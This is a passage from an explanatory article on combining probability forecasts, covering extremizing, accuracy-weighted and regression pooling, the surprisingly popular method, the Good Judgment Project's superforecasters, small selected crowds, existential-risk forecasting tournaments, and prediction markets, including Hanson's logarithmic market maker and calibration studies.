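The last figure is higher than 0.93 because the pool model uses a different assumption about separate evidence. The calculation that gave 0.93 assumes that members take separate noisy readings of the same fact. In the pool model, members whose information does not overlap hold different parts of the information that decides the event, and these three would together hold 60 per cent of it.

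The formula requires estimates of δ and λ. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar estimate them from the forecasts on a single question, reasoning that well-informed forecasts tend to lie far from 0.5 and that members with the same evidence tend to agree. Such estimates must be uncertain, because forecasts can also agree without any shared evidence, as in the coin example. Their rule still had a better Brier score than the mean on 123 real questions (0.123 against 0.132).

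### When extremizing makes a forecast worse

Extremizing makes a group's forecast less accurate when members share most of their evidence. Suppose that when forecasts look like those in the example, the event happens 70 per cent of the time. Moving the forecast from 0.70 to 0.85 then worsens the expected Brier score by 0.02. If the event happens 93 per cent of the time, the same move improves the score by 0.05. Teams of superforecasters (people selected for top accuracy in a forecasting tournament) often need little or no extremizing, which Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar attribute to how much their members know and share. Extremizing also increases the error if members are already overconfident.

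A less obvious danger is to push away from the wrong starting point. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about one day in ten. A forecast of 0.4 there is a strong statement in favour of rain. Suppose two forecasters with separate evidence both say 0.4. Extremizing away from 0.5 with a factor of 2 lowers the group's forecast to 0.31, while Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.1 raises it to 0.80. The first step in the right direction is to measure each forecast from the base rate:

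L(p̂) = L(p₀) + a × [average of L(pᵢ) − L(p₀)]

The same correction can reverse the conclusion in the original example. If the event's base rate is 0.8, the forecasters who said 0.6 and 0.7 have found evidence against it, and the third, who said 0.8, has found no evidence either way. If the forecasters' evidence is separate, the group's forecast should be 0.47, which is lower than any member's.

Sometimes the best forecast is closer to the base rate than the mean is, or on the opposite side of the base rate from the mean. If one Phoenix forecaster says 0.02 and another says 0.3, their mean of 0.16 is above the base rate for rain. But the first forecaster has stronger evidence, and combining the two forecasts gives 0.07, which is below it. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, a later version of the work by Lichtendahl and colleagues, tested a rule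 that could move forecasts either way. The rule made the average less extreme in 18 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the data set. It did this much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate.

Sevilla found that the starting point also mattered on 899 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, where 36 per cent of the events happened. Extremizing from 0.5 with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor gave a Brier score of 0.126, and extremizing from 0.36 gave a better score of 0.120. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting from 0.36, because Sevilla took that base rate from the same questions.

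### Weights from past accuracy

All the rules so far treat members alike. If the group has a track record, it can give more weight to members who have done well:

p̂ = w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N, with weights that add up to 1

One simple method weights each member's forecast in inverse proportion to their past Brier score. If the forecaster who said 0.8 has a past score of 0.10 and the other two have scores of 0.20, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the group's forecast is 0.725. This method assumes that past accuracy reflects lasting skill. It also ignores overlap in members' information, so two accurate members who rely on the same newspaper both get full weight. Because the result is an average, it can't fall outside the range of the members' forecasts.

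The age of a forecast can matter, as well as the forecaster's record. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* describes a project in which the average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.331, against 0.465 for chance. Averaging only the most recent 30 per cent of forecasts improved the score to 0.276.

### Weights learned by regression

Regression chooses the weights that would have produced the best forecasts on past questions. In its log-odds form the rule is

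L(p̂) = b₀ + b₁L(p₁) + … + b_N L(p_N)

The weights need not add up to 1, so the method can learn how far to extremize as well as how much to trust each member. With three members and b₀ = 0, weights of 1/3 give the average of the log-odds, weights of 2/3 extremize that average by a factor of 2, and weights of 1 treat the members' evidence as separate. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version without b₀ and a simpler one that applies learned weights directly to the probabilities.

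Weights can be negative when forecasters share information. Suppose the prior is 0.5, the forecaster who said 0.6 knows only the news, and the other two each know the news and something else. Adding the log-odds of the two better-informed forecasters counts the news twice. Subtracting the first forecaster's log-odds removes the duplicate, so the right weights are −1, 1 and 1, and the combined forecast is 0.86. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) fitted a regression to the forecasts of 15 AI models, and nine of the models received negative weights.

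Regression works only if the members keep making the same kinds of error and there are enough past questions to reveal them. It fails when the members change or the new questions differ from the old ones.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reports the prevailing view that simple averages usually do better than complex models, and notes that human experts seldom answer enough questions to support elaborate rules. Simple averages do well partly because good weights often improve accuracy very little. Suppose two members of a group make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The ideal weights, 0.6 and 0.4, give a variance of 0.600, while equal weights give 0.625, only 4 per cent more. If a short lucky streak leads the group to put a weight of more than 0.7 on the better member, it does worse than with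 equal weights.

Short records make such mistakes likely. If two forecasters have long-run Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.20, and the gap between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 400 questions for the average gap to reach twice its standard error. Few panels of experts have answered 400 questions together. Peng and colleagues had at least 500 past questions to fit two weights for each pair of AI models, and in that case learned weights clearly beat equal ones.

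Simple averages leave some of the members' information unused. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues separated three ways pooling can improve geopolitical forecasts, which are reducing random noise, reducing bias, and extracting more of the members' information. Simple averaging helped almost entirely by reducing noise, while more complex methods did all three. Extremizing is a reasonable compromise for a group with a modest record of past forecasts, because it requires one number for the whole group instead of one for each member.

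### Asking members to predict one another

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule that works for groups with no track record. Each person gives their own answer and predicts the percentage of others who will give each answer. The rule picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets a larger share of the votes than people predicted on average.

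Most people wrongly say "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Suppose that 60 per cent say "yes", and that 90 per cent would if it really were the capital. If people know both rates but are unsure whether Philadelphia is the capital, they will predict a "yes" vote between 60 and 90 per cent. The actual vote is 60 per cent, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and the rule picks "no".

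*Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) works through a similar case, asking whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Suppose 30 per cent of people correctly say west and expect only 15 per cent of others to agree. The other 70 per cent say east and expect 10 per cent to say west. The average prediction for west is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.5 per cent. The method selects west because 30 per cent chose it, more than predicted.

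Asking people how confident they are would not replace asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which ideal respondents would cast the same votes with the same confidence, although the right answer is yes to one and no to the other. The two cases differ in the knowledge that members share, which their predictions reveal.

They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. It reduced errors by 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others would split fairly evenly. The economist Aurelien Baillon explained in MIT's account of the research that if everyone predicts a 50/50 split, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's.

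The artworks show how the rule deals with repeated evidence. Everyone knows that expensive art is rare, so each person leans towards a low price. A vote counts this shared knowledge once per voter. For a work worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30 per cent chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals had only a 10 per cent chance of doing so. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 per cent.

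Rutchick and colleagues then tested the rule on future events, registering their plans in advance. They compared the rule with majority voting and with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight. The table shows the percentage of outcomes each method predicted correctly.

| Events and forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 football games, all students | 53.9 | 51.4 | 62.0 |
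| Same games, students who did best on a knowledge test | 59.0 | 60.2 | 62.0 |
| 110 US election races, all online workers | 79.1 | 80.0 | 86.4 |
| Same races, workers who did best on a knowledge test | 79.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 |
| 465 basketball games, mostly fans and bettors | 65.9 | 67.3 | 68.2 |

The gains over majority voting were small, and the statistical forecasts were better every time. This is to be expected, because the rule works best when a minority knows the answer and also knows that most people don't, as with Philadelphia. Before a football game, nobody knows the result, and the better-informed members have only a slight advantage for the rule to use.

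## What tournaments with human forecasters found

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Five university-led teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities for world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012. Each team chose how to recruit volunteers and combine their forecasts. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that more than 25,000 people made well over a million forecasts. The benchmark was the simple average of the forecasts from a control group, whose members worked alone and without training.

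The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won the IARPA tournament. IARPA stopped funding the other university teams after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best pooled forecasts beat the control group's average by 60 per cent and the other teams by 40 per cent. These figures appear to be reductions in the Brier score. They are evidence on the hardest of the four tests, whether a group beats rival systems, but only for rivals that also pooled human forecasts.

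### What training and teamwork added

The project was also an experiment. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its first two years, which covered 199 questions. The 2,246 people who started all had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests, so even the "ordinary" forecasters were an unusual group. They received the same small payment regardless of accuracy and competed for places on a leader board.

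The researchers randomly assigned people to conditions. In the first year, some had no training, some learned to construct and question scenarios, and some took a course in probability. Each course lasted about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some forecasters worked alone, some worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, some joined online teams of up to 25, and the rest traded in a prediction market. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could change their forecasts at any time.

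Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and the probability course worked better. Seeing other people's forecasts helped, and belonging to a team helped more. The table shows how individual forecasters did in the second year, with the published Brier scores halved to fit a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second-year forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
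| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, probability training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training and teamwork partly substituted for each other. Untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, while trained and untrained teams were equally accurate in the last week. The benefit of working in a team also grew over time. Among untrained forecasters, team members scored 17 per cent better than people working alone in the first week and 38 per cent better in the last. Teammates sharing news would produce this pattern, and Mellers and colleagues found that members who commented more were more accurate.

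*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) collects figures on teamwork from Tetlock's book on the tournament. Teams were 23 per cent more accurate than individuals, but only about 10 per cent more accurate than the "wisdom of the crowd", presumably because averaging had already given the crowd some of the same benefit.

### Where the project's lead came from

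Tetlock and colleagues estimate the size of four separate gains.

| Source of the gain | Compared with | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | Forecasters on the other teams | 10% |
| Training | No training | 10% |
| Teams and prediction markets | Working alone | 10% |
| Statistical pooling | An unweighted average | 35% |

The percentages come from different comparisons, so they cannot be added together. The control group was drawn from the project's own recruits, so the remaining explanations for the lead over it are training, teamwork and pooling. If those three effects multiplied, they would cut the control group's score by about 47 per cent. The superforecasters may account for much of the difference between that and 60 per cent.

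Statistical pooling looks like by far the most valuable ingredient, but the term covers several techniques. The project's best algorithm extremized the pooled forecast, discounted old forecasts and gave some forecasters more weight than others. Discounting old forecasts matters a great deal when a question stays open for three months, and giving extra weight to people with good records is a form of selection. The value of extremizing is in some doubt, because an expert whom Kokotajlo interviewed thought, based on more recent data, that its success in the tournament was a fluke.

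### Superforecasters

After the first year, the researchers took the five most accurate people from each of the 12 experimental conditions, about 2 per cent of the total. They called these 60 people superforecasters and put them in five teams of 12. Some experts the researchers consulted expected little from this, because people who come top partly by luck tend to do worse the next time.

The superforecasters beat every other group by a wide margin. Their forecasts in the first week of a question were about as accurate as those of untrained people working alone in the last week. According to Tetlock's book, over all four years their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than those of regular forecasters 100 days ahead.

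Mellers and colleagues found no sign that the accuracy of superforecasters as a group fell back towards the average, though individuals moved up and down. Kokotajlo reports that about 70 per cent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and that the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years was 0.65. Luck alone would have let only about 2 per cent keep their status, so much of the difference was skill. But a correlation of 0.65 also implies some falling back. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2 per cent would be on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean in one year and only 1.6 better the next.

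Something must therefore have made up the loss, possibly the elite teams or greater effort. Superforecasters made 7.8 predictions per question, against 1.6 for members of regular teams, and answered one and a half times as many questions. The title of superforecaster may also have motivated them. All 60 received the title and joined an elite team at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how well the same people would have done without either. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tested the effect of the title.

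Other signs of skill were available before anyone had a track record. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), which analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants, found that the better forecasters scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness. They also spent longer on their forecasts and revised them more often. A model that combined personal traits, working conditions and behaviour had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy, making it about as good a predictor as the previous year's score.

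### The pooled forecast against the best individuals

The most accurate individual in the second year was a superforecaster called Doug Lorch, who beat the control group's average by more than 60 per cent. The project's pooled forecast beat the same average by 78 per cent. This suggests that the pool outperformed everyone, but elsewhere in his book Tetlock seems to say that only Lorch did better than the pooling algorithm. Kokotajlo could not reconcile the two statements. On either reading, the pool passed the second test. Someone choosing one forecaster in advance would have had to pick Lorch from 60 superforecasters to have a chance of matching it.

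The project's forecasts were also 25 to 30 per cent more accurate than those of a separate prediction market inside the intelligence community, where professional analysts with access to classified information traded. The two sides pooled their forecasts differently, which may explain some of the gap, so the result doesn't settle which side had the better individual forecasters. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters, but later changed the wording to the project's "best-performing aggregation method".

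Superforecasters remain the usual standard for human forecasting, although the best AI systems now score about the same on one public index, as Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*

### Small groups chosen by track record

If past accuracy predicts future accuracy, a group might forecast better by dropping most of its members, but relying on the single best one is risky. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012) gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, the most accurate of about 50 economists on a *Wall Street Journal* panel in the second half of 2005. In the next half-year, Sohn's forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

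Mannes and colleagues propose ranking people by past accuracy and averaging the top three to six. This needs a much less informative track record, because the record only has to identify some of the better members. It also keeps most of the benefit of averaging, which comes from the first few people. They tested the method on estimates by nearly 1,400 experimental participants and on about 28,000 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which Reia and Fontanari found that economists shared so much error. Small groups consistently beat the member with the best record, and did at least as well as the whole panel.

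The formula for the effective number of independent members shows when five people should beat hundreds. Suppose nobody is biased and errors are equally correlated within both groups. To match the average of 300 people, the five must have a typical error smaller than the crowd members' by the following amounts.

| Correlation between members' errors | Reduction in typical error that the five need |
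|---|---|
| 0 | 87% |
| 0.05 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 2% |

If forecasters' errors were independent, hardly any group of five would be skilled enough to beat the full crowd. If the correlation between errors were 0.8, the rough estimate for economists given earlier, almost any real difference in skill would be enough. The selected five have less of an advantage if they resemble one another more than the rest of the crowd does, which may happen when they share the same training and sources.

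In *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Soll explains that the average economic forecast of the ten economists with the best records over the previous five quarters was more accurate than the full panel's, and that adding more people made the average worse. In a later paper, Mannes, Soll and Larrick recommended using the top five, though groups of 5 to 13 did about equally well.

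*A Comparison of Small Crowd Selection Methods* (Olsson and Loveday, 2015) tested whether small groups of economists chosen for their past accuracy forecast better than the whole panel. It used American and European surveys from 1999 to 2013, with panels of 20 to 58 economists. Groups chosen on their accuracy over the previous four quarters had a mean squared error 16 per cent lower than the whole panel's, on average, and beat it in 87 per cent of the comparisons. Groups chosen on all past quarters were no more accurate than the whole panel on average, perhaps because older results are a poor guide to a forecaster's current accuracy.

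Olsson and Loveday did better with a method that starts from the whole panel and repeatedly removes the member whose departure most improves the average forecast. It cut the error by 26 per cent and left about ten people. Unlike a ranking by individual accuracy, this method can keep a mediocre forecaster whose mistakes offset everyone else's. The exact figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because they compared ten methods on the same data and chose a one-quarter record for most of them after seeing that it worked best.

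A far larger test came from fantasy football, in which participants assemble imaginary teams of real English Premier League players. Each week they name a captain, whose points count double. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (2014), Goldstein, McAfee and Suri ranked 61,635 participants using only results from earlier seasons. They then calculated how many points a group would have earned in the 2012/13 season by always choosing its members' most popular captain.

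A participant picked at random earned 212 points on average, and the whole crowd's choice earned about 280. Groups of the highest-ranked participants earned more than 300 at every size up to 10,000. Of those 10,000 people, 93 per cent earned less than 300 with their own captains, so the groups beat nearly all their members as well as the full crowd. Their lead over the very best participants was less certain, because the top ten averaged about 302 on their own.

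Goldstein and colleagues offer a simple model of why extra voters can do harm. The best member picks the better of two players 80 per cent of the time, and each further member is a little worse:

chance that member m is right = 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.98^(m − 1)

Each member of the crowd is right more than half the time and errs independently, but the majority is most accurate with 61 members. The 61st is right 59 per cent of the time, and later members know so little that their votes add more noise than information. By the normal approximation, the majority is right more than 99 per cent of the time with 61 members but only about 62 per cent with 10,000, well below the best member alone. Condorcet's theorem does not guarantee an accurate majority here, because the members' average competence falls towards one half as the crowd grows.

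### Rare and distant events

ACE mostly avoided long-range and very unlikely events. Questions generally closed within a year, and a superforecaster told Kokotajlo that the organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10 and 90 per cent. One question was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 per cent and lowered their estimates over the following weeks. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than the 0.66 of untrained people working alone. The teams may still have made the more sensible forecast, since a single outcome isn't enough to tell whether the true chance was 15 or 20 per cent.

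The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered much longer horizons and much smaller probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants deliberated in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded both accuracy and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

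The two groups largely failed to persuade each other, and their forecasts of the long-run risks did not converge. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the institute's follow-up with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried side, all experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. Pooling estimates this far apart helps little, because the result depends on the pooling rule. The mean of the two figures is 10 per cent, but averaging their log-odds gives 1.7 per cent.

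By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved, all of them short-range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate on these questions, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate than two trivial formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

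Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If scores were normally distributed, that would put the median forecast near the 84th percentile of participants, close to where Simoiu and colleagues' crowds ranked over 20 questions. The median comfortably passed the first test. It did not pass the fourth test, because there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula and no evidence that it beat the trend formula. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, and such formulas do well on these.

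Superforecasters and experts shared their largest misses. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters' median forecast was that direct air capture would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts' was 0.60 million. It removed 0.01 million. Experts were closer on AI and superforecasters on green technology, but pooling their forecasts would have left most of the error on both subjects.

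The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. It had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run views to trust. Scoring the small probabilities directly would take very many questions. If a type of disaster has a true probability of 1 per cent, a forecaster who says 0.1 per cent will on average have a Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 1 per cent. It would take about 2,000 independent questions for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

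## Prediction markets as a way of pooling information

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents then implies a 60 per cent chance, as *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains. Trading sets the price, so nobody has to collect forecasts or choose a rule for combining them.

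According to *Ideometrics*, the economist Robin Hanson laid the conceptual foundations for prediction markets in the late 1980s. The University of Iowa launched one of the first working examples, the Iowa Electronic Markets, in 1988. The largest exchanges today, Kalshi and Polymarket, take bets on elections, wars, sport and the weather.

### How trading moves the price

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and a trader has good reason to think the event is 80 per cent likely. Each contract is worth 80 cents on average to this trader, so buying looks profitable. As the trader buys up the cheapest offers, the price rises. The trader stops buying when the price reaches 80 cents, or sooner if they run out of money or don't want to risk more. Someone who agrees with the current price has no reason to trade. People who know nothing about the event can also stay out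 of the market, whereas a simple average would give their guesses the same weight as everyone else's.

Traders can also learn from the price, so a market can combine separate pieces of evidence. In the earlier example of a basket with a fair coin and a two-headed coin, two people who saw different flips land heads should each put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3, but their joint forecast should be 4/5. In a market that opens at 1/2, the first person buys until the price is 2/3. The second knows that this price reflects a different flip, combines it with their own, and buys until the price is 4/5. The method fails if both saw the same flip and the second trader does not realise it, because the price will still rise to 4/5 when it should stay at 2/3.

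In *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, Crosier (2026) traces the case for prediction markets to the economist Friedrich Hayek. In 1945 Hayek argued that no planner could gather the facts needed to run an economy, because those facts exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by different people. Prices let people act on facts they don't know. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

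Most traders seem to contribute little of the knowledge in a market's prices. Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026) reports that 3 per cent of traders made the prices accurate and that the majority in effect funded this accuracy. A market may therefore work rather like the small groups that Mannes and colleagues chose by track record, except that nobody has to choose the members.

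### What a price reveals about beliefs

A price is not simply the average of what traders believe, because some bet more than others. In one convenient case, each trader tries to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, which leads people to bet in proportion to what they own. If they also stick to their own opinions, the price is the average belief weighted by wealth:

price = (w₁p₁ + … + w_N p_N) / (w₁ + … + w_N)

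Suppose Ann has $1,000 and believes an event has a 0.9 chance of happening, while Ben has $3,000 and believes the chance is 0.5. The price will be 0.6, and Ann will buy 1,250 contracts from Ben. If the event happens, Ann ends up with $1,500 and Ben with $2,500. If they hold the same beliefs about the next question, its price will be 0.65. Successful traders thus gain influence, much as in a rule that weights members by past accuracy, though lucky traders do too.

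The economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 how much this reading depends on the way people bet. Suppose instead that all traders have equal budgets and stake everything on whichever side looks profitable. At a price of 60 cents, every 60 cents bet on "yes" is matched by 40 cents on "no", so 60 per cent of the money is on "yes". The price then shows only that 60 per cent of traders put the chance above 0.6. The average belief across all traders could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84. Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that under more realistic assumptions the price is usually close to the average belief.

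### Why anyone would trade

In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved that if rational traders start from the same prior and have nothing to gain except from private information, they will not trade, because each would take the other's willingness to trade as a sign that the deal is a bad one. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz had described a related paradox in 1980. If prices already reflected all information, nobody could recover the cost of gathering it, so nobody would gather it.

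Real markets avoid this problem because some people bet for fun, out of loyalty or from overconfidence, and lose money on average to better-informed traders. The Yale finding fits this explanation. Prices can't be perfect, because some errors must remain to reward the people who look for them. A dull but important question may attract too few of these casual, loyal or overconfident bettors, in which case somebody has to subsidize the informed traders.

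### Hanson's market maker

Hanson designed a program that does this. It is always ready to buy or sell, at prices that follow from a formula, and its losses are the informed traders' reward. Let qᵢ be the number of shares sold so far that pay $1 if outcome i happens. The program keeps track of a total cost,

C = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_n/b))

and a trader pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The current price of outcome i is

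pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(q_n/b))

so the prices of all outcomes add up to 1. The organiser chooses b, which controls how many shares it takes to move the price.

With two outcomes and b = 100, each outcome starts at 50 cents and C starts at 100 ln 2, or 69.3. Buying 50 "yes" shares raises C to 97.4, so the shares cost about $28.10 in total, and the price of a "yes" share rises to 62 cents. The table shows what happens as people buy more.

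| "Yes" shares sold | Price of "yes" | Total paid by traders | Program's loss if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| 50 | 0.62 | $28.1 | $21.9 |
| 100 | 0.73 | $62.0 | $38.0 |
| 200 | 0.88 | $143.4 | $56.6 |
| 500 | 0.99 | $431.4 | $68.6 |

The organiser can lose at most b ln n, where n is the number of outcomes, and so knows the maximum subsidy in advance. Here it is $69.3. Raising b to 1,000 would let people trade more without moving the price much (50 shares would move it only to 0.51), but it would also raise the maximum loss to $693.

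The formula also connects to the log-odds rule, because in a market with two outcomes the log-odds of the price are (q₁ − q₂)/b. Independent evidence and shares both add up on this scale, so with b = 100, evidence that doubles the odds justifies buying about 69 more shares, whatever the price was before.

The maximum loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so a market with a thousand outcomes costs about ten times as much to subsidise as one with two. *Joint-outcome prediction markets for climate risks* used the rule in pilot markets with large two-dimensional grids of outcomes. Meteorologists and climate scientists quickly learned to trade in them, and some connected their own models directly to the market.

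### Markets against polls

Election markets have the longest record. Joyce Berg, Forrest Nelson and Thomas Rietz (2008) compared prices on the Iowa markets with 964 opinion polls from the US presidential elections of 1988 to 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74 per cent of the time. But a poll measures how people would vote that day, and early leads tend to shrink. Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien (2008) adjusted the polls for this, and their forecasts were more accurate than the market's prices.

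A fairer comparison gives similar people the same questions and varies only how they answer. In a Good Judgment Project study published in 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a "prediction poll". Across 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polled forecasts. But when the researchers combined the forecasts using the project's statistical method instead, polls of teams were more accurate than the market, especially in the early stages of questions that stayed open for a long time.

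Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, found that who made the forecasts mattered more than whether they used markets or team polls. Small elite crowds did better than larger ordinary ones with both methods, while the methods themselves were statistically tied. Hanson's market maker also gave more accurate prices than an ordinary market in which traders had to find one another, and its advantage was mostly on questions with little trading.

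Researchers have also traded on whether published scientific findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. *Predicting replicability* describes four projects in which researchers first answered a survey and then traded through Hanson's market maker. If a price above 50 counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings (73 per cent) and the surveys about 68 of 103 (66 per cent), according to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*. The markets' advantage is modest, and some of it may come from traders considering each finding a second time.

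### Markets against other rivals

Predicting tomorrow's weather is a harder test for markets, because professional forecasts are so good. Kalshi sells contracts on different ranges for the next day's high temperature, such as "82–83°F", and together their prices give a probability distribution. Crosier compared five years of these prices in seven American cities with leading American and European forecasts. In six of the cities, the market beat the most accurate public forecast, the National Blend of Models. Across all seven, the market's typical error was about 10 per cent lower than the Blend's after only an hour of trading. From one update to the next, the official forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it.

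This is good evidence on the fourth test, whether a group beats the best rival system. But the traders could read every public forecast before they bet, and some may have had private ones. The 10 per cent measures what they added to the professionals' forecasts, and a market without those forecasts might do much worse.

Markets have a smaller advantage over panels of experts. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that Kalshi's prices were about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey and Bloomberg's consensus forecasts, and more accurate than the consensus on consumer prices. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that pooled forecasts from superforecasters beat Polymarket on central-bank decisions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that result.

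Prediction markets may not need real money. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026), a market operator recalls an experiment in which a play-money market and a real-money market competed with 1,947 individual forecasters. The two markets came 6th and 8th, and the few people who beat them would have been hard to identify in advance.

In *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, Decker (2026) studied what happens when extra money enters a market by chance. People who win a bet on Polymarket tend to put their winnings into the kinds of market they already trade in, so an election result can, for example, send money into weather markets for reasons unrelated to the weather. These windfalls had no short-run effect on prices or accuracy. Decker notes that the prospect of a larger market could still lead people to build better forecasting methods.

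### Calibration over a million questions

In October 2026 *PNAS* published the largest test of calibration so far. Dickerson, Shinitzky and three co-authors, in a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Metaculus has no betting, so the results do not come only from markets. The forecasts spanned ten years and 12 subject areas, and were made hours to years in advance.

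Events that prediction markets gave a probability of *p* per cent happened about *p* per cent of the time, according to the abstract reproduced in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). The Russian-language NEWSru.co.il report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) explains that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. After that, they became more accurate mainly because participants got better at telling which events would happen.

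The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Opposite biases can cancel in an overall figure. If contracts at 70 cents paid out 60 per cent of the time on wars and 80 per cent of the time on elections, an equal mixture would look perfectly calibrated. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration in Kalshi's political markets also varied with trade size, a pattern that did not clearly hold on Polymarket.

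Even perfect calibration would not show that traders know much, since the rain forecaster who said 0.5 every day was perfectly calibrated too. Splitting the Brier score into three terms separates calibration from knowledge:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

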